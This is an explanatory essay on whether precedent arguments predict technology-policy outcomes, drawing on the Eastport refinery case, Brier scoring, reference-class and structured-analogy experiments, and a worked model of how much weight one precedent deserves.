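# Do Arguments from Historical Precedent Predict Outcomes in Technology Policy?

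## What a precedent argument claims and how to score it

People who argue about new technologies often make precedent arguments, predicting that a present case will turn out as one named past case did because the two are alike. An opponent of a new material expects it to turn out like asbestos. An opponent of an export rule recalls that the American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s and gave up. Governments often use such arguments too. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites a finding by the political scientist Khong that most of the early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts from analogies. It also cites a count by Breuning in which analogies made up a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on the first American programme of development aid. Frequent use is not evidence of accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires a clear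 statement of the prediction, a known outcome and a scoring rule.

### The Eastport refinery

In 1973 the Pittston Company applied to build an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, close to the Canadian border. Supertankers up to a quarter of a mile long would arrive several times a week through Head Harbor Passage, which has tides of up to about twenty feet and 750 to 1,000 hours of fog a year. Pittston needed a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff first had to write an environmental impact statement. In it they compared Eastport with Milford Haven, an oil port in Wales that had operated for nine years without a major spill.

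Green and Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, use the case as an example of a search that stopped too early. By their account, EPA's decision makers picked Milford Haven as the most comparable site, looked no further and approved the refinery. They attribute to Stewart and Leschine (1986) the objection that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. On 15 February 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground in the entrance to Milford Haven. About 72,000 tonnes of crude oil escaped over the following days, according to *SEA EMPRESS, Wales, UK, 1996*, a case record from ITOPF, the tanker owners' spill-response body.

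The Milford Haven analogy helped the refinery get its permit in September 1981, but it was not the only reason. According to the First Circuit's *Roosevelt Campobello International Park Commission v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1982), a federal appeals court's ruling on the permit, EPA's regional office moved to refuse it in January 1979 because a spill might harm endangered whales and bald eagles. Two years later an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the agency, overruled the regional office and called the risk of a major spill "minute". He relied mainly on Coast Guard assurances, computer simulations of a tanker in the channel, and testimony about currents, fog and wind, with Milford Haven as a supporting point.

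The judge also had a very different estimate from a firm called Engineering Computer Opteconomics. Using worldwide spill statistics, the firm had calculated a 48% chance of a major spill, meaning a loss of at least 365,000 barrels, if the refinery ran for 25 years. The judge set such statistics aside as unreliable or meaningless and said that the particular site was the better guide.

In August 1982 the court vacated the permit because it found that EPA had not used the best available data. Nobody had yet run simulator trials with real tanker pilots or surveyed the bottom of the channel. *Pittston Oil Refinery*, by the Natural Resources Council of Maine, which had fought the project from the start, reports that Pittston abandoned it in 1983. No supertanker ever sailed to an Eastport refinery, so nobody can know whether the forecast of safety would have come true.

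### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the Eastport argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Milford Haven took in large tankers and had no major spill. (The past case ended in X.)
- Eastport is like Milford Haven in the respects that decide whether tankers spill oil. (The present case is like it in the relevant respects.)
- Therefore Eastport will probably have no major spill. (So expect X.)

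Every precedent argument has this form, and any one of its lines can be wrong. In the Eastport argument, the first problem was the word "ended". Milford Haven's record was still open, and nine years without a major spill were weak evidence about its risk. Suppose the consultants' 48% was right and Milford Haven ran the same risk. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is about 2.6% a year, so a port that dangerous would still have about a 79% chance of nine clean years in a row (0.974 to the ninth power). At that level of risk, it would take about 115 clean years for the record to be a one-in-twenty surprise.

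The claim that Eastport was like Milford Haven depended on the Coast Guard later finding ways to offset Eastport's added hazards. Pittston's witnesses testified that Eastport was less hazardous, with a better-shaped channel, a better navigation system and planned limits on when ships could move. But Eastport also had dense fog and a rockier bottom. The judge answered that the Coast Guard would make up for these with operating procedures, which it would write after the simulator trials.

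Even if both premises hold, the conclusion requires some idea of how often cases that are alike in these respects end alike, which people who argue from precedent rarely supply. Calling those respects "relevant" is also a causal claim. Someone who compares two harbours by channel shape and traffic control assumes that these factors cause ships to run aground. The Sea Empress had a pilot aboard and the weather was average, according to HM Coastguard's *Marking 30 years since the Sea Empress oil spill*, but she missed the centre of the channel and struck the Mid Channel Rocks. The computer simulations that the judge accepted for Eastport could not test that kind of error because they had no human pilot.

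### Other uses of a precedent

Some people, such as accident investigators, use a past case to explain what happened rather than to predict. MAIB's *Grounding of oil tanker Sea Empress and the subsequent salvage operation* (1997), the official British inquiry, covers the accident and gives safety lessons and recommendations. Such an explanation can be correct without showing how often tankers run aground.

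Campaigners use precedents as warnings. The year before Pittston applied, the Norwegian tanker Tamano tore its hull on a ledge in Casco Bay, further down the Maine coast, and spilled about 100,000 gallons of oil. The Natural Resources Council of Maine pointed out that the Tamano was smaller than the tankers proposed for Eastport and was sailing in easier waters. The spill was a good reason to take the danger seriously, and it would still have been one if tankers had served Eastport for decades without an accident.

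Planners look at practice elsewhere to find options and learn their drawbacks. EPA's staff considered mooring the tankers at an offshore buoy near Portland instead of bringing them to a dock, but rejected the idea partly because of the chronic spills associated with such moorings.

Only predictive uses of precedent can be scored. Someone who says "this could happen here" is right whatever follows, and someone who proposes an option makes no claim about the future. Speakers mix these uses, and comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often combine all of them in the same paragraph. Asking the speaker for a probability usually clarifies which use they mean.

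The probability has to be a number, because words can be misread. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the American joint chiefs of staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a roughly 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He allegedly took that to mean better odds than that.

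### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, which states in advance what event by what date would show it right or wrong. Mellers and colleagues, who ran a large forecasting project for the American intelligence agencies' research arm, give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. The judge's "minute" risk at Eastport had no such criterion, while the consultants' 48% specified a place, a period and a size of spill. By the consultants' threshold, the Sea Empress, at roughly half a million barrels, would count as a major spill, and the Tamano, at about 2,400, would not.

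Green and Armstrong asked experts to forecast how eight real conflicts would end, giving them three to six possible outcomes to choose from for each. This fixed what would count as a correct answer, but the options did not include dates.

Another difficulty is that policy forecasts are usually conditional on the government allowing something. If the government doesn't allow it, the forecast can't be scored, as Eastport also illustrates.

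The probability can come from a reference class, a set of past cases of the same kind as the one in question. The share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate. Mellers and colleagues describe base rates as perhaps the most common way to measure risk, and give the yearly chance of dying in a flood in the United States, 1 in 8 million, as an example. The consultants at Eastport did the same with the world's oil spills. A single precedent is in effect a reference class with one member.

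The method is hard to apply when a risk has no obvious class, perhaps because the event has never happened. Some writers also hold that every event is unique in some way and that everything depends on how one draws the class. The judge at Eastport made a version of this objection when he refused the worldwide statistics, and choosing a class remains a problem even for those who disagree with him.

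Forecasters who start from the base rate are taking the outside view: they judge a case by what usually happens in its class. Those who reason from the particulars of the case are taking the inside view. Green and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the ministry of education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one member, who had long experience of such projects, to recall similar teams. About 40% of them had given up, the man said, and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was probably below average. It took eight years. The same man, with the same knowledge in his head, had not used it until somebody asked. (This is one anecdote,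 of course, and people repeat it because the outside view came out so well.)

Forecasters can combine the two views. Mellers and colleagues trained theirs to consider several reference classes before turning to information specific to the event. With that approach, the Eastport judge could have started from something like the 48% and then asked how far the channel, the fog and the planned procedures should move it. He would have needed strong evidence to lower that estimate to "minute".

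### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose that a parliament has banned some technology and the question is whether it will repeal the ban within five years. One forecaster remembers a famous ban that collapsed and says 90%. Another finds that parliaments repealed one in five comparable bans within five years, and says 20%. The figures are invented, and the scores come out like this:

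| Forecast | Parliament repeals the ban | The ban stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, from the precedent | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 20%, from the base rate | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50%, from no information | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The forecaster who trusted the precedent scores almost perfectly if the repeal happens, but more than three times worse than a 50% forecast if it does not.

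What each can expect over many such questions depends on how often repeals really happen. If the true frequency is q and the forecaster always says p, the average score tends towards

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same for every forecaster because it comes from the uncertainty of the events. The first is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters can't improve their long-run score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If q is 0.2, a forecaster who says 90% averages 0.65 and one who says 20% averages 0.16. Their average scores are equal when q is 0.55, halfway between the two forecasts. Above that, the 90% forecast, based on the precedent, scores better.

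Readers of older studies should check which version of the score each one uses. Brier's original rule adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the one that did not happen. For a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. Even specialists mix up the two versions. Mellers and colleagues define the score as a sum over outcomes, but for a 60% forecast that Assad would stay, they print the single-term scores of 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he falls. The sums they write out come to 0.32 and 0.72.

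### Luck, and why one result settles little

Suppose again that parliaments repeal one such ban in five. Then one time in five, the forecaster who said 90% will beat the one who said 20%, scoring 0.01 against 0.64, even though the precedent was a poor guide. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent reason to say 90% will look wrong one time in ten.

Scoring more questions reduces the role of luck. Over three bans with unrelated outcomes, the forecaster who always says 90% comes out ahead only if parliaments repeal at least two, which has a chance of about 10%. The chance of coming out ahead falls to about 6% over five bans and 0.6% over ten. Ten predictions about the same ban, all drawn from the same precedent, give little more evidence than one because their outcomes are related.

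Mellers and colleagues separated skill from luck by scoring their volunteers repeatedly. Between 2011 and 2015, the volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, and each year the researchers picked out the top 2%. These forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year.

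The same test would work on precedent arguments if someone collected them before the outcomes were known. Anyone who collects them afterwards will mostly find the ones people remember, and people remember them for how they turned out. In the Eastport case, Milford Haven became a standard warning against careless analogy partly because a tanker ran aground there thirteen years after Pittston gave up. Nobody has had a reason to write about a comparison between two harbours that both stayed clean.

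## What experiments show about forecasting from precedents and from base rates

Forecasting experiments avoid the bias towards memorable cases because the researchers choose the questions first and score every answer. Few deal with technology policy. They cover road and building costs, the outcomes of disputes, film revenues and world politics, so applying their results to a debate about a new technology takes some judgment.

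### Reference-class forecasting, step by step

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained the reasoning behind reference-class forecasting in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence department that they republished in 1979. In their main example, an editor considering a new novel has read the manuscript and may also know how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on their knowledge of the case, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their work will take, even after years of missing their own deadlines. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent mishaps that could happen, each with a 7% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is below one half.

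Their correction has five steps, which they illustrate with the sales of a book:

1. Choose a reference class with outcomes on record, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Find the average and the spread for that class. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars. The editor likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such impressions predict sales. One way is to ask the editor how often she could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more. If she says 80% of the time, doubling that and subtracting one gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means never being wrong.
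5. Move the estimate towards the average accordingly: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no ability to predict sales should predict the average, 4,000 copies, for every book. Good information about a case narrows the range of likely outcomes less than people expect. If predictions and outcomes correlate at 0.4, the range for one book is still 92% as wide as the range for its whole class.

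An expert may object that a forecaster who follows these steps will almost never predict a best-seller. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but answered that a fallible editor who tries to identify exceptional books will also wrongly pick many ordinary ones. They also said that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

One of their suggestions is to change the quantity being compared, which can create a usable reference class for a project that seems to have no precedent. The costs of two development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, for example, but a forecaster can compare the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets.

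In 2003 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, took the idea to company executives. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes one of the experiments they used. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the other students in their subject. A second group first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their average expectation was 20% lower, though still overconfident. The first group also knew the scores but did not have to think about them before answering.

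Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the method into a budgeting rule for public works. In his version, a forecaster finds a class of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. He and the consultants Cowi collected data for the British transport ministry on 172 completed road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, and compared each project's cost with its planners' estimate.

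Suppose planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. In the reference class, half the road projects overran their estimates by 15% or less, and 80% overran by 32% or less. A ministry willing to accept an even chance of an overrun would budget £115 million, or £132 million if it wanted to cut the risk to one in five. It doesn't have to predict what might go wrong on this motorway. The planners can argue for a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than the people who planned the other roads.

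The method was first used in practice in October 2004, on a plan for an Edinburgh tram line. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for surprises, about £320 million in all. Engineers from Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures instead. They estimated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. They warned that both figures were probably low because the plan was at an earlier stage than those in the class. According to the online encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting*, the tram opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast based on the class was closer than the promoters'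 estimate, though still far too low.

### Tests on large projects

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two methods that project managers commonly use. Monte Carlo simulation draws possible costs and delays at random many times and adds them up. Earned value management compares the work done so far with the plan and projects the final cost from that. They found that reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

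The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) gives more detail of the test. The test covered 56 construction projects and used four reference classes, from the whole sector down to projects by the same company. The narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke also scored the methods on stability, meaning how little a forecast changes during the work. Reference class forecasting easily did best on this measure because it produces one forecast before the project starts and never revises it. Its advantage in accuracy is more meaningful, but it held only when the class was large enough and similar enough to the project.

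Their test used projects that had already finished, whereas Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined what happened after Britain made the method compulsory in 2003. Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that date with 68 American ones whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. Half of the British projects should have stayed within budget, and 62% did. The American government wanted 70% of its projects to stay within budget, but 53% did.

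Park's most striking result is that average British overruns fell from 38% to 5%, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The 38% came from an earlier Treasury study of 50 large public projects of many kinds, because the government no longer had the original files. Thirty-five of the 39 newer projects were roads, and Flyvbjerg's average overrun for roads was only 20.4%. Raising a road's budget by 15% turns a 20.4% overrun into one of about 4.7%, close to the 4.66% average that Park found for British roads. The match may be partly luck, given how widely the projects varied, but it suggests that the forecasting method succeeded, because roads cost as much as before and the ministry had learned to expect it.

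The method helped much less with forecasting any single project. Park's British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. She also left out cancelled projects, which probably include some of the worst, and cost increases from before the design was complete. Budgeted money also tends to get spent, so a generous forecast can help cause the spending it predicts.

Other tests gave mixed results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri's *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs* used 420 public buildings in Turkey, with three quarters for building the models and the other 104 for testing them. Reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts from builders' rough estimates made before the design exists. Once detailed designs were available, simple regression and a type of neural network did better. The UK government's review also describes a study of Saudi infrastructure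 in which a model of the causes of past overruns beat reference classes, and a study of 65 projects at a chemical company, which concluded that the method suits only large, uniform sets of projects. For eight car factories, combining a reference class with a statistical model gave a more accurate forecast than either alone.

These results are fairly consistent. A base rate is most useful early, when forecasters know little about the case, and becomes less useful as they learn more. The review favours the method and comes from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database, but it also reports the tests in which other methods did better.

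The new data in the same review suggest that estimates from small classes can be unreliable. The median overrun for rail was 40% in a class of 46 projects and 19% in a class of 355. For roads, the overrun that 80% of projects stayed within rose from 32% to 47%, so the £132 million motorway would now need £147 million. Some of the change may come from differences in which projects the consultants could find. The review also says that 20 to 30 similar projects, more than most policy debates have, are enough for a robust class. That seems inconsistent with a rail figure that halved when the class grew beyond 46.

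### Structured analogies

When cases are scarce, forecasters have to work with the few they can think of. Green and Armstrong tested a method for this called structured analogies. An administrator describes the situation to experts, who list as many similar past cases as they can, note similarities and differences, and rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10. For each case, they also mark which possible outcome of the present situation best matches how that case ended. The forecast is then chosen by a fixed rule, which in this study was to take the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

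One expert, for example, compared a telephone company's hostile bid for a rival with three precedents, rating the similarity of a bank takeover at 8 out of 10, a merger of government agencies at 4 and a merger of two facilities at 3. The bank takeover had ended in a sale at about the price first offered, so that became the forecast.

The researchers wrote short accounts of their eight conflicts and disguised most of them so that experts would not recognize the outcome. They threw out eight responses from people who did. They recruited by e-mail, mostly through lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting. Some experts got the analogies questionnaire, while others simply chose the outcome they thought most likely. Five people who knew what had really happened rated the options, which settled which answer was correct. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

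| Conflict | By chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding on a new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's proposal to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
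| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Experts who forecast the outcomes of eight conflicts using their own judgment were right 32% of the time, barely better than chance at 28%. With structured analogies they were right 46% of the time. Analogies improved accuracy in seven of the eight conflicts, but by varying amounts. In the manufacturer's decision, the conflict closest to a question of technology policy, the two methods were right 38% and 36% of the time, which is no real difference.

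Experts who recalled more analogies made more accurate forecasts. Those who tried to find analogies and thought of none were right 34% of the time, those with one 38%, and those with two or more 56%. Experts who had two or more and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

The 38% figure is the closest to an ordinary precedent argument, in which someone thinks of one case and expects the same ending. It is only four points above the result for people who thought of no case. The rise to 56% is harder to interpret. It did not come from averaging, because the rule used only the top-rated case, except to break ties. Perhaps the best of several cases is a better guide than the first that comes to mind, or perhaps people who can name several cases know more about the subject. Green and Armstrong could not separate these explanations because they did not tell participants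 how many cases to recall.

They also tried pooling all 210 analogies in four ways, for instance by choosing the outcome that most of the cases pointed to. Accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. The closest case did better than the pooled cases in this study, which is evidence in favour of single precedents, though only when an expert has picked the case from a list and rated it before anyone applies the rule. In 22 instances an expert's personal forecast contradicted the cases he or she had listed. A quarter of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right in 45% of the same instances.

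General experience did not help. Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists improved on chance slightly less than those with fewer, and people who rated their experience with similar conflicts highly did worse than people who did not. Experience of the past case itself, whether the forecaster's own or that of someone close to them, did seem to help. Forecasts from such cases were right 49% of the time, against 37% for cases known from books, news or other second-hand accounts. Discussing the problem with colleagues took longer and did not improve accuracy.

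The study has serious weaknesses. It covers only eight conflicts, so one or two of them can move the averages a lot, and the 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts across all eight. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Fewer people were willing to do the longer questionnaire, so those who completed it may have been keener or better informed.

The statistical tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in favour of analogies. For the main result, the test measures how often a gain this large would appear if the two methods were equally good and chance determined which did better in each conflict. Eight conflicts give 256 possible combinations of which method did better. In 11 of them the average gain is at least as large as the observed one, which gives the published probability of 0.04. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles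 it to about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

There was little earlier evidence. Green and Armstrong found one relevant experiment, in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who had to recall similar tasks were less optimistic and were twice as likely to finish earlier than they had estimated. In a marketing study, sales forecasts for two products based on analogies were no better than an expert buyer's.

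### One familiar case or a whole class

Business research more directly compares reasoning from a few cases with reasoning from many. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies. In one, on private-equity investments, using a reference class led to better decisions than using a few analogies that the decision maker already knew well.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on one of its investments by working through the plan from start to finish, and the median answer was about 50%. The group then filled in a table comparing the investment with similar ones and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on those investments. The exercise did not show which figure was right, since that depends on how the investment turned out.

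In their other study, Lovallo and his colleagues forecast film revenue with a method they called similarity-based forecasting. They formed a class of past films and gave more weight to the ones that people judged most similar to the new film. This beat regression models, which predict revenue from measured features such as budget. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says the class was 40 films matched on genre, actors and story line. Volunteers saw only a poster and a line or two of description, and rated how similar each film was to the new one. Adding those ratings to the usual variables reduced the average error to 25%.

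Lovallo took the result to the head of a film studio and asked how large the studio's own errors were. The studio head said 100%, an offhand estimate that is not comparable to the measured 25%. He usually forecast from one past film and had never used more than two. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next films and charge only if he helped. The studio head declined because he expected to hold the job for only a few years and did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

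The film result shows that similarity is informative, because forecasts improved when the closer films in the class of 40 counted for more. Using only the closest film is an extreme version of the same adjustment. Green and Armstrong's experts did best using only the closest case, while Lovallo's private-equity investors did better using the class. The difference may come from how the cases were collected. Green and Armstrong pooled cases that dozens of experts recalled, including some that the experts themselves rated as poor matches. Lovallo's classes came from a systematic search on fixed features.

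A search for comparable cases can be quick. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to inform American strategy in Iraq. This took him 36 hours according to McKinsey Quarterly, and 48 or 72 according to Lovallo. McKinsey Quarterly says the list influenced important decisions, but nobody seems to have turned it into a forecast that could be scored.

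### Training forecasters in world politics

The largest experiment on policy-like questions is the tournament that Mellers and her colleagues ran for the American intelligence agencies. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the tournament tested whether training improves forecasts. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Each year, the researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to a control group or to a training course lasting less than an hour. The probability course covered base rates, updating on new evidence, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases.

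Training lowered Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the second year, the average fell from 0.39 to 0.34 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. The gains were modest, but the course was very short, and they appeared every year with new questions.

The gains may not have come from the lessons on base rates. In the first year, another group took a course that taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine best and worst cases. These exercises are closer to the inside view, yet the group improved by 11% and did as well as the group that learned about base rates.

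The evidence for base rates in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters who explained their forecasts could tick which of ten principles they had used. Only the principle of using comparison classes, the course's name for reference classes, was associated with significantly better scores. Forecasters ticked it on 580 of their 6,714 explanations. Considering other perspectives and holding post-mortems were associated with worse scores, the latter probably because people do post-mortems after a bad forecast.

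The finding is a correlation between forecasters' self-reported reasoning and their accuracy. The researchers adjusted scores for question difficulty, which removes one obvious explanation, but they could not rule out that forecasters who think about comparison classes are also more careful in other ways. Some questions may also have had a clear comparison class that anyone could have used, in which case the forecasters who reported using one were those who made the effort. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles had no effect.

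Still, in a tournament with questions about civil war and the eurozone, forecasters who said they had looked for comparable cases were more accurate than the others, which counts against the objection that every event is unique.

### When the pattern has stopped

A base rate helps only while the conditions behind it last. Forecasters call a change in those conditions a structural break, and some recent AI forecasts have clearly missed one. AI agents now search the web and produce probabilities much as human forecasters do. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the 20 April 2026 ranking from ForecastBench, a public test. The median forecast of the human experts scored 70.9 and the best AI system scored 67.9, where higher is better.

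FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a blog post from a company that sells AI forecasts, looks at bad forecasts by agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The questions come from a set called BTF-2, which *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) classes as a backtest, meaning that it scores agents on events from before the test. The post describes three failures:

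- The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months during 2025. The agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year. There was none. The earlier amendments had led up to a large package in September, ahead of a legal deadline in October, and after that there was nothing left to do.
- The Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the question was whether it would lose 8% by the end of 2025. The agent said 85%. An election was six days away, with the incumbent ahead, and investors usually welcome that sort of result. He won, the peso jumped about 10% the next day, and it ended the year about 5% down.
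- No election for mayor of New York had drawn 1.3 million ballots since 2001. The agent gave a 25% chance that the 2025 election would. But the earlier races had not been competitive, and the 2025 primary had already drawn as many voters as recent general elections. The turnout was 2.2 million.

These forecasts had Brier scores of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.56, all worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. In each case the agent relied on a short run of events, and asking why the run had happened could have revealed that the cause had gone or changed. In its notes on Iran, the agent even mentioned that the September package might reduce the need for further action, but it still gave 95%, reasoning that a pause would contradict the established pattern.

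FutureSearch's author reports seeing this error more often than its opposite, but did not count either, and found the examples by searching through failures. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes confident and wrong, and a few of those misses will be easy to explain as broken patterns. Measuring how often agents would do better by trusting the pattern less would require a full set of forecasts, good and bad.

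## How much weight one precedent deserves: the arithmetic

A simple model shows how the closest case could do best in Green and Armstrong's study while a whole class of cases did better in Lovallo's. It also lets us calculate how far one precedent should move a forecast.

### The model

Suppose a new technology's outcome is 1 if it ends in disaster and 0 if it does not. The base rate p is the share of new technologies that end in disaster. Some past technologies resemble the present one, and the outcome correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how strongly the outcomes of similar cases are related. If ρ is 0, one case's outcome is no guide to another's, and if ρ is 1, similar cases always end alike. The model uses the same ρ for every pair of similar cases, including pairs that contain the present one.

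The examples below use p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, which are invented figures. Two unrelated cases would both end in disaster with probability p², or 4%. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p), or 4.8 percentage points. Out of 100 pairs of similar cases, the average numbers are therefore:

| | Present case ends in disaster | Present case does not |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent ended in disaster | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Precedent did not | 11.2 | 68.8 |

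These similar cases end alike 77.6% of the time, only about 10 percentage points more often than unrelated cases, which would end alike 68% of the time because most technologies cause no disaster.

Another way to picture a ρ of 0.3 is to imagine several kinds of technology. In a quarter of the kinds, 58% of cases end in disaster, and in the rest 7% do. The overall rate is still 20%, and two cases of the same kind have a correlation of 0.3.

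### Copying one precedent

A forecaster who ignores precedents and always forecasts p has an expected Brier score, or loss, of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the example. This loss comes entirely from the uncertainty of the events.

Another forecaster copies the precedent, saying 100% if it ended in disaster and 0% if it did not. Her squared error is 0 when the two cases end alike and 1 when they differ, so her expected loss is the chance that they differ. Each of the two ways of differing has probability p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which gives a loss of

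2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

In the example, copying the precedent's outcome gives an expected squared error of 0.224, much worse than the 0.16 from forecasting the base rate. Copying does better only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so ρ must be above 1/2, whatever the base rate. With p at 0.2, similar cases would need to have the same outcome more than 84% of the time.

Few people who argue from a precedent claim certainty, but lowering the forecast to 90% doesn't help much. As with the two forecasters of the repealed ban, a forecast of 90% beats one of 20% only when the true chance is above 55%. After one disaster, the chance of another is 8.8 out of 20, or 44%. One disaster would raise the chance to 55% only if ρ were about 0.44.

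### Averaging several precedents

Now suppose the forecaster takes n similar cases, chosen without regard to how they ended, and uses the share that ended in disaster as the forecast. On average this forecast equals p, so its expected squared error is the variance of the outcome, plus the variance of the forecast, minus twice their covariance (a measure of how far they move together). Write v for p(1 − p). The three quantities are:

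- the variance of the outcome, v;
- the variance of the forecast, v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n;
- the covariance, ρv.

Putting them together gives

v(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/n),

which is lower than the base-rate forecaster's v only if ρ is above 1/(n + 1). The threshold is 1/2 for one precedent, 1/3 for two, 1/4 for three and 1/6 for five. In the example, two precedents still do worse than the base rate, with a loss of 0.168. Three do better, with 0.149, and five bring the loss down to 0.134.

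### Weighting the precedents

Copying and ignoring are both extreme choices. A forecaster can instead start from the base rate and move part of the way towards the precedents:

forecast = p + w × (average − p).

The best w is the covariance divided by the variance of the average, which simplifies to

w = nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For one precedent, w equals ρ, so the forecast should move from the base rate toward that precedent's outcome by a fraction ρ of the gap between them. In the example, a disaster moves the forecast from 20% to 44%, as in the table of pairs, and a safe ending moves it from 20% to 14%. Kahneman and Tversky made the same correction to the editor's sales estimate, with the editor's impression in place of the precedent.

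The expected losses in the example are:

| Forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.160 |
| One precedent, copied | 0.224 |
| One precedent, weighted by 0.30 | 0.146 |
| Five precedents, averaged | 0.134 |
| Five precedents, weighted by 0.68 | 0.127 |
| An unlimited number of similar precedents | 0.112 |

If ρ is above zero, one precedent used properly always reduces the loss, by the fraction ρ². That is 9% in the example and only 1% if ρ is 0.1.

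One very close precedent can predict better than any number of looser ones. Suppose one case has a correlation r with the present case, and the others have a lower correlation ρ. Properly weighted, the close case alone has a loss of v(1 − r²), and an unlimited number of looser cases have a loss of v(1 − ρ). The close case therefore has the smaller loss if r² is greater than ρ. If ρ is 0.3, r has to be above about 0.55. This could explain why the closest case did best for Green and Armstrong's experts, and why weighting films by similarity helped Lovallo and colleagues.

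### The same formula in insurance

Insurers have to decide how much a customer's own claims should affect that customer's premium. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an online actuarial textbook, explains the usual solution. The insurer gives the customer's record a weight of n/(n + K), where n is the number of observations, such as years of claims, and gives the remaining weight to the average for customers of the same type. K is the typical year-to-year variance in one customer's losses divided by the variance between customers' true averages. If customers differ a lot and each one's losses are steady, K is small and the insurer relies mostly on the customer's record.

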